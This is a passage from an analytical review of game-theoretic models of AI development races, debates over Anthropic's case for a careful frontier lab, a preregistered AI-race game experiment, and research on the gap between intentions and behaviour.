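Here *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1 in the score, a team has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. The original model is the limit as *m* approaches infinity.

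More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. As decisiveness (*m*) approaches 0, the gain from cutting safety disappears and every team chooses complete safety. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two teams that know they are nearly level increase safety quickly as the race becomes less decisive, because taking a risk then does little to help either one win. Teams that know only their own capability respond more slowly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the main effect of public information is that teams discover they are far apart and compete less hard.

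This considerably weakens the case for secrecy. A developer that cites the 2013 paper to argue that hiding its progress makes everyone safer would also have to show that small leads nearly always decide the race, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

The historical support is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists learned how much uranium they would need. Estimates in 1939 and 1940 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk. The American government then funded the project heavily and tested the bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised its enmity towards Germany at about the same time. The physicists also investigated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found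 it improbable, so the test is not a clear case of neglecting safety.

Another extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues fits AI better because it counts the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas the incidents in 2026 involved agents from several companies. In the extended model, both teams take fewer precautions, because each loses just as much speed by being cautious but now receives only part of the benefit. When neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.5 and both teams' precautions count equally, each team's safety is a quarter lower than when only the winner's precautions count (unless the race was so mild that they would have chosen complete safety anyway).

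### When a developer that is behind gambles

A bigger lead always makes the leader safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but a lead can be dangerous if it leaves the follower desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn enough to deploy safely, but its rival may finish first.

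A simplified case shows when the laggard gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d* and otherwise loses. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. Waiting is therefore worth −*e*, and deploying is worth −*d* − (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*. Deploying is better when

*e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*

With a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of winning, the laggard gambles if its enmity is above 0.33. If its chance of winning is 2%, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.83. A laggard with no chance of winning never gambles, since losing is better than a disaster.

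In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard cuts corners under the same two conditions, when its enmity is high and its less advanced technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. The leader may then also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Under these conditions, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. If either its enmity or its capability is low, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. At very low enmity, both states wait until the technology is safe.

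The draft therefore disagrees with the 2013 model about what a lead does, mainly because a laggard in the draft can win by luck without first overtaking the leader. The draft describes AI better than the 2013 model if a company with a slightly weaker model could still win by releasing it sooner or with fewer safeguards. That seems plausible for ordinary products, where an early release can attract customers. It is less plausible if the winner is whoever first automates AI research, because releasing a weaker model early would not help with that.

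If Stafford and colleagues are right, competitive position could matter a great deal without showing up in a rank correlation. The most reckless developer would be in the middle of the ranking, able to win but only by taking risks, while those at the top and bottom would take fewer. xAI looks like such a developer, since it has ample money and capable models but has often been behind the leaders, and its safety record is poor. One company is weak evidence, though, especially as Google also did badly on safeguards and has less reason to be desperate.

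Making the technology safer can also increase the overall danger. In one of the draft's examples, with one state ahead and an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard prefers to wait, and above 20%, so does the leader. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy and leave the world in more danger. At higher enmity, both may deploy even at 21%, in which case the same research reduces the danger. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so states that fail to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one.

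### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms racing to build AGI divide their money and computing power between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. This agrees with the 2013 result on the number of teams, but here total resources stay fixed, so the extra danger comes only from dividing them among more firms.

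Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

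An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose five firms could race to build AGI. Safe AGI is worth 4 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, building AGI first is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10, or −0.2, so no firm would build it if it were alone. But if the other four are going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out can expect −3. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it can expect −3 + 0.2 × 2.8, or −2.44. Each firm therefore does better by joining if the others race, even though all five would be better off if none did.

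The firm would still do slightly better by joining, with an expected value of −2.98, even if the extra competitor raised the chance of catastrophe to 35%. The other four would each lose 0.5 from the added danger, but the firm does not count their losses. This is the *hazard externality*, the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two other reasons to race, impatience for the benefits and competition for the prize.

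In such a race, a chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% builds AGI, and so does one who puts it at 3%, so worry would not predict who races. The Harris School says the model helps explain why some leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Several founders gave essentially the same reasoning for starting their companies. It depends heavily on the belief that others will build AGI regardless. A founder who wants to build AGI has a motive to believe this, and if enough founders believe it, they make it true by building AGI themselves.

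*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result. Its "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, which contradicts the common idea that a sufficiently terrible risk will make everyone slow down. Some of this growth may be close to true by definition, because a worse catastrophe makes more deployments count as losing ones. The substantive claim is that firms do not slow down in response, which is plausible only if a firm expects to suffer the same damage whoever causes the catastrophe.

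In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on market size. Below the critical size, more resources can make AGI safer because firms have enough to spend on both speed and safety, while above it they make a catastrophe more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore do harm when there are only a few firms, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down. In some other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up or slow down throughout the race.

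### When competition favours safety

Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI product now or test it first and decide later. An early release wins market share, but it also publicly reveals whether the product is safe. Because the firms' technologies are similar, the rival learns something about its own product without having to release it. When a product is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, the advantage of being first can cause a race to the bottom. When the risk is higher, each firm may wait for the other to release first. At still higher levels of risk, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

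A company that delays a release may be waiting for a rival to make the first mistake rather than acting out of concern for the public. This caution helps nobody if that mistake is irreversible. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and so stop the harm. That holds for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a pathogen or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

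*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) makes a stronger case for competition. It models businesses that buy access to a language model and use it to serve customers, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. An unsafe answer costs the business money through lost reputation or penalties. The business can reduce these costs by paying for extra safety training, and lower costs let it sell more and take customers from its competitors. Competing businesses therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

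In an example based on Tsoy's profit formula, two agencies sell similar products to a market of 1,000 customers, and each earns a profit of 46. If safety training reduces the first agency's cost per sale from 0.4 to 0.3, its profit rises to 75 and its rival's falls to 36. The first agency would pay up to 29 for the training. If the two agencies decided together, they would pay no more than 19, because that is how much the training adds to their combined profits.

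Tsoy reaches the opposite conclusion from the race models because safety makes a firm more competitive in his model and less competitive in theirs. His model assumes that a firm bears the losses from accidents its unsafe system causes, that extra safety training does not make the system less useful, and that there is no prize for being first. It covers only less serious errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the two kinds of model can both be right about different harms. Tsoy's model fits prompt injection, which customers want fixed, while the race models fit safeguards against a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

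Even in Tsoy's model, competition improves safety less among frontier developers than among their customers. A frontier developer is usually the provider that sells access to an AI model, and Tsoy finds that this provider may invest too little in safety because it must bargain over fees and does not receive the full value of the safety it adds. Minimum safety standards would raise investment, though strict ones could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

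Liability could make conditions in the race models more like those in Tsoy's by requiring whoever causes harm to pay for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. But in practice, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to order it to pay.

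## Race models: what one cautious developer can change

Several founders justified building frontier AI by saying that others would build it anyway. Anthropic's leaders make the more ambitious claim that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful too. Critics reply that such a company mostly gives its rivals one more competitor to beat. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 help test these claims, because the developers in them respond to what a cautious rival does.

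### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is that it is "necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It gives four reasons. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge the answer, is one such method. Researchers also need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can produce convincing evidence of it.

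Anthropic acknowledged the drawback in the same document. It had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then released it when other developers had nearly caught up.

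The other half of the argument is the "race to the top". Amodei expects Anthropic to compete for staff and to influence the industry by publishing safety methods that other companies can adopt and risk analyses that help society oversee AI companies. If Anthropic found that AI could not be made safe, it planned to use its evidence to persuade the world's institutions to stop dangerous development. Governments would probably take such a warning more seriously from a company with a leading model than from a campaign group.

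Amodei concludes that Anthropic can lower the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Anthropic's effect on risk depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, a less careful company might have taken Anthropic's place, or the race might have had one fewer competitor.

### The critics' case

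Amodei concedes that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His critics think he underrates this drawback. In a forum thread on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader accepted that the company needed money, and so needed products and deals with larger firms, but thought the result looked like "an accelerated race". The reader added that even a one in three chance that safety is close to unsolvable would be a high risk of disaster to accelerate towards.

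Zvi argues that Anthropic is in two races, one to superintelligence and one to better standards, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei says that a company in second place can also influence its rivals, though less powerfully, and Zvi takes this as a reason not to push for first place. He also doubts some of the evidence for this influence, because job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

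In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei has also said that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, so they disagree mainly about how much power to leave with him until there are rules.

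### When two firms would both rather slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government help. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

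In what Fudenberg and Koh call the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader goes as far above the threshold as it finds worthwhile, then stops until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*.

Whether this pays depends on how capability affects profit. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, where α is larger than β. Suppose that the firms start level at the threshold, discount future profits at rate *r*, and face a constant hazard λ (the chance of disaster per year, roughly) whenever they are above the threshold. If both pace forever, profits grow at *g*(α − β), and each firm is worth this multiple of its current annual profit:

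1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the risk of losing everything works like extra discounting, and the multiple is

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing pays at least as well when the first denominator is no larger than the second:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β), which means λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If *g* is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. At these values, both firms prefer pacing once racing carries a risk of about 5% a year.

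Both firms may race even when they would rather both pace. A firm that slows down alone loses growth from its own progress and gets nothing in return, because its rival keeps advancing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 in the example. When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, the firms may end up either both racing or both pacing.

With a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.15, each firm is worth 10 times its annual profit if both pace and 6.7 times if both race. But a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens would be worth less than 6.7 times its annual profit if it slowed down until the rival caught up. Anthropic's behaviour has a similar pattern. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, as The Straits Times'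 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the shorter wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Public statements are easy to make, but in this middle range they may do more good than that suggests. Each firm wants to pace if the other will, so a leader who says it wants this gives the other firm a reason to expect it to pace. Below 0.05, such statements achieve nothing, because each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does.

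### Why unconditional restraint can backfire

Pacing in the middle range depends on a threat, such as that both firms will race forever once either stops pacing. In the example with a hazard of 0.1, a firm facing this threat is worth 10 times its annual profit if it keeps pacing and 6.7 times if it races, so it keeps pacing. If its rival would pace no matter what, racing would make the firm worth 20 times its annual profit. A developer that paces unconditionally therefore gives a profit-seeking rival a strong reason to race.

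A threat to race works only if rivals believe it, and they may not believe a company that sincerely fears AI and has warned of catastrophe.

Position also matters, because the danger in the model depends only on the more advanced firm. A careful developer that is behind cannot reduce the danger by stopping. A leader can hold the frontier at the threshold, but not for long if its rival races. When *g* is 0.5 and the lead is worth six months of full-speed development, the rival catches up in a year. This supports Amodei's view that a careful company can do more when it is ahead, although the model does not account for how much the company sped up the race to get there.

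Faster safety research could change the outcome more permanently. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds 0.09, so the two firms in the example could no longer settle into a race. This result depends on the full hazard appearing as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard builds up gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

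The firms also have to start waiting early enough. In the same example with *g* at 0.5, two firms that are level with each other wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed development above the threshold. If they are further above it, the wait would take more than 3.2 years, and both prefer to race. The model cannot show whether Amodei is right that 2023 was too early to slow down, because its threshold rises at the same speed however capable the firms' AI is.

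### Hidden capabilities and harm to others

The results so far assume that each firm can see immediately when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for some time before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase by responding later. In the running example, if the hazard is 0.1, both firms can keep pacing as long as new capabilities become public within just under six years. At a hazard of 0.06, the limit is about a year. Above 0.15, the delay no longer matters, because a firm would not gain by racing ahead even if its rival always kept pacing.

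Transparency therefore helps in the newer model, whereas in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities could make the race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in the newer model can change speed in response to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company could shorten the delay. This gives some support to the one step Anthropic took alone in September, provided that the evaluators can tell rivals what they see. An evaluator who must keep a new AI model secret would not help a rival detect a race. Zvi says that the access companies have given so far falls short of what they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

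Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs each firm only its own future profits, and they note that firms which count any of society's losses would pace more readily. At a hazard of 0.04, racing is worth 11.1 times annual profit and pacing 10, so purely selfish firms race. In a small extension of the model, both firms would prefer to pace if each also counted harm to others worth at least 2.5 times its annual profit at the time of the disaster. A real catastrophe would do far more harm than that, so leaders would need to count only a small part of it. But if only one firm counts it, the other still races.

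### How much faster competing labs go

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

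When the labs race, they put half their computing power into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets that share at the same level for every lab to maximise their joint value, the period takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. If every lab also puts 25% of its computing power into safety, the chance falls to 4.1%.

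These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and he sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose that share.

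Two forces, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, make racing differ from the common rule. Gan compares them by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the industry's total hazard before a lab accepts it. For a single lab, the delay lowers expected value by 0.25% through discounting and by 2.5% through worse odds of winning. The lab counts only a third of the reduction in hazard, so it requires a reduction of three times the sum of these losses, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, no lab loses ground to a rival and the labs count the whole reduction, so 0.25% is enough.

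Gan also removes each force in turn. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the danger its own research creates for the three labs, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest therefore closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if done first and 39% if done second, an average of 65%. In a milder scenario, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average drops to 44% and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

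The 33% figure is the most relevant to intentions. Even if every lab took full responsibility for the danger it created for the group, competition for the prize would still make catastrophe more than five times as likely as under a common rule.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then has a single lab cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, 0.06% of its computing power, while the other two respond as they like. They cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three followed the rule. A milder limit achieves a similar fraction of its full effect. If one lab limits itself to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

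Most of the reduction from near-complete restraint comes from the careful lab's own work becoming safer. By the paper's formulas, the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed at all. Rivals also won't always slow down in response. When three labs are nearly tied and one slows slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's business. If it is worth less, they speed up.

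In theory, labs could also escape the race by publishing every capability discovery immediately. None could then get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. A single lab cannot bring this about, because publishing alone would help rivals that kept their own discoveries secret. Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing its capability research therefore makes sense for a lab acting alone.

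The table compares restraint with other changes to the race among three labs, using Gan's main scenario.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, all three labs race | 75% |
| A fourth lab joins | 81% |
| Only two labs race | 53% |
| One of the three almost stops capability research | 57% |
| Every lab puts 25% of its computing power into safety | 54% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | 44% |
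| A common rule limits capability research | 6% |

In this model, the critics are right that another competitor makes the race more dangerous. Even a third lab that almost stops leaves the world slightly worse off (57%) than if it had never existed (53%). This difference depends on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed does not grow with the number of labs, so each lab counts a smaller share of it when another joins. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the two cases are almost the same. Restraint alone therefore cannot justify founding a careful lab, unless a careless one would otherwise have taken its place.

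But the table also supports Anthropic's claim that its influence matters more than its own caution. In this scenario, persuading every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe slightly more than one lab almost stopping on its own, and doubling the productivity of everyone's safety research reduces it much more. The doubling lowers the chance to 44%. It would lower it to 32% if labs kept capability research at half their computing power, but they use part of the added safety to go faster.

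### Influence the models leave out

Neither model explains why rivals would copy a careful company. In both, firms care only about their own value, and any change in safety research comes from outside. Outlook India reported that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on independent evaluators, which is some evidence of copying. But rivals can copy an easy practice without slowing down, and this one example does not show that they would copy a long delay.

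Staff movement between companies could help or hurt safety. A company that loses good candidates to a more careful rival has a reason to become more careful itself, as Amodei describes. But if the most safety-minded people leave to join that rival, fewer remain to object at the companies they left. Both effects could be large, but the models include neither because they don't represent staff.

Regulation may matter most, because a common rule reduces the danger far more than any other change in the table. Labs could not easily keep such a rule voluntarily, since each would gain by speeding up again, and an agreement among competitors may also raise antitrust problems. A careful company that persuaded governments to impose the rule could therefore more than offset the danger it added by joining the race.

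Gan's figures let us roughly calculate how persuasive the company would have to be. Suppose that without the company two labs would race with no prospect of a common rule, leaving a 53% chance of catastrophe. If the company joins and races, the chance is 75% without a rule and 6% with one. Joining lowers the risk only if it raises the chance of getting the rule in time above (75 − 53) / (75 − 6), or about 32%, which is a lot to ask of one company. The requirement would be lower if the company also improved its rivals' practices, and it would disappear if another racing lab would have taken the company's place anyway. It would be higher if governments might have acted without the company's help, or if the company used its influence to obtain rules that mainly protected its own lead.

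## Experiments on intentions, pressure and falling behind

Race models assume that developers respond to a lead or a reckless rival in whatever way serves them best. Experiments can check how people actually respond. The most relevant one is an online game that simulates an AI race, and older psychological research covers the broader question of why people fail to act on good intentions. None of the participants ran an AI company, so the results apply to AI developers only indirectly.

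### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online. Each player acted as a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player 1 step ahead and an Unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

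The winner also risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Tied players also faced this risk, but losers did not.

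The table gives the expected earnings, in units, of a player who makes the same choice in every round, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Player always chooses | Rival always chooses | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

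If these were the only two strategies, Unsafe would always earn more than Safe at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60% or 90%, each player would do best by matching the rival, and two Safe players would earn far more than two Unsafe ones.

### The predictions that failed

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. This fits an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, careless development prevails in a short race if the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of careless development relative to careful development. With *s* at 1.5, the threshold is 78%, which lies between the experiment's two risk levels.

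The players did not behave this way. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

The other registered prediction was that people's general willingness to take risks would influence how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play in any of the analyses.

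This second result provides little evidence about safety attitudes, because the gamble measures how people feel about risking their own money, while a safety attitude mostly concerns harm to others. An Unsafe winner could lose only their own earnings, so people who cared about others had little reason to play differently from people who did not.

The first result is more surprising, but the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers ran them on different dates, and 43% of the players in the 90% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. They added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as the model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from each of the other groups is just statistically significant, but this treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they were reacting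 to each other. When the researchers allowed for this, the differences were no longer significant.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, gave Han funding for the project. The paper puts the failed predictions first, which is some reassurance that the funder's views did not shape the reporting.

### Reactions to a rival

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory findings like these are less reliable, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

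The main regression covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. It estimates how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe, meaning the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe. A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was roughly level in the race and had chosen Safe in the previous round, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

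The result is weaker in the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which lets each pair have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. In that regression, the rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from differences between pairs. But players who copy each other also end up alike, so this regression may remove some of the real reaction.

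The experiment's closest measure of a player's intention is the first move, made before the rival has acted. Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing it later, though this result is only marginally significant. A rival's Unsafe move was associated with 1.8 times the odds. The first move is still a poor measure of intention because it can also be a tactic.

### Does falling behind make players less safe?

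The evidence on competitive position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for the first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is not significant (p = 0.113).

The effect also depends on what the players had just done. If a player's own last move was Unsafe, the coefficient rises by 0.466 and becomes positive. Adding up the coefficients for each case gives the following results.

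| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of one more step of lead on the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | × 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | × 0.93 |
| Unsafe | Safe | × 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | × 1.23 |

The paper does not give standard errors for these sums, so the last two rows are not good evidence that being ahead makes players more reckless. They do suggest that being ahead did not make players more cautious when they had just chosen Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the case in which a lead clearly helped made up a minority of the data. In the simpler regressions, which estimate one average effect of position, leading players were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

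Those averages could still hide a real effect. Playing Unsafe is the quickest way to get ahead, so the leaders include many players who were inclined to do that anyway. This would make a lead seem to restrain players less than it does. Controlling for the first move removes some of this bias, and the estimated restraint becomes stronger when the researchers do so.

The word "drives" is still too strong. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. They did not give players leads at random. An experiment that gave one player, chosen by coin flip, a two-step head start would be a much better test.

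The game's rules could also explain any recklessness among players who are behind. Losers cannot suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the higher payment each round. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same can expect about 7 units. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind, never risks a setback and can expect about 17 units. A trailing AI company does not have this protection, because its systems can cause damage whether or not it wins.

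A catastrophe would also affect people who never took the risk. If the players had shared the setback, a Safe player could still have lost everything because of the rival's choices. That might have made caution seem pointless, or made people more careful because they were endangering someone else. Han and colleagues say the conclusions of their earlier model hold when the racers share the damage, but its simulated players tend to copy whatever strategy earns more, so an experiment is needed to show how real people would respond.

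### How much intentions change behaviour

The race game did not measure whether players intended to be safe. Psychologists have studied intentions mostly in ordinary life, for example by asking people whether they intend to exercise and checking later whether they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of about 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour in such studies. Squaring this figure shows that intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016).

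This probably exaggerates the effect of intentions, because people who already exercise tend to intend to continue. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) summarises a newer set of reviews in which the correlation is 0.42, falling to 0.22 after controlling for past behaviour. The corresponding figures for attitudes, meaning how favourably people view the behaviour, are 0.30 and 0.14. Attitudes add almost nothing to predictions of change once intentions are known. A leader's general worry about AI should therefore predict their behaviour less well than a decision to do something specific about it.

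Experiments give a better estimate of cause and effect. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person therefore had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%.

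Even the 0.36 may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Conner and Norman report that the same review included 15 other experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident. However, experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, which would be hard to explain if intentions made no difference.

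Later reviews disagree about the size of the gap between changes in intentions and changes in behaviour. Across 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 but behaviour changed by only 0.15. In McDermott's review of 25 experiments on exercise and diet, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour changed by 0.41.

The gap between intentions and actions comes mainly from people who mean to act and then don't, rather than from people who act without meaning to. Competing goals are one reason. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which subtly reminding people of the goal of moving fast made them less likely to carry out their intention to drive safely. AI developers face a similar conflict between speed and safety. However, similar experiments with subtle reminders have often failed to replicate.

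Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions had changed little and 0.27 among those whose intentions had changed more. Specific goals also work better than general ones. By this standard, Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones is more informative than its mission, because it is clear what would count as keeping the promise.

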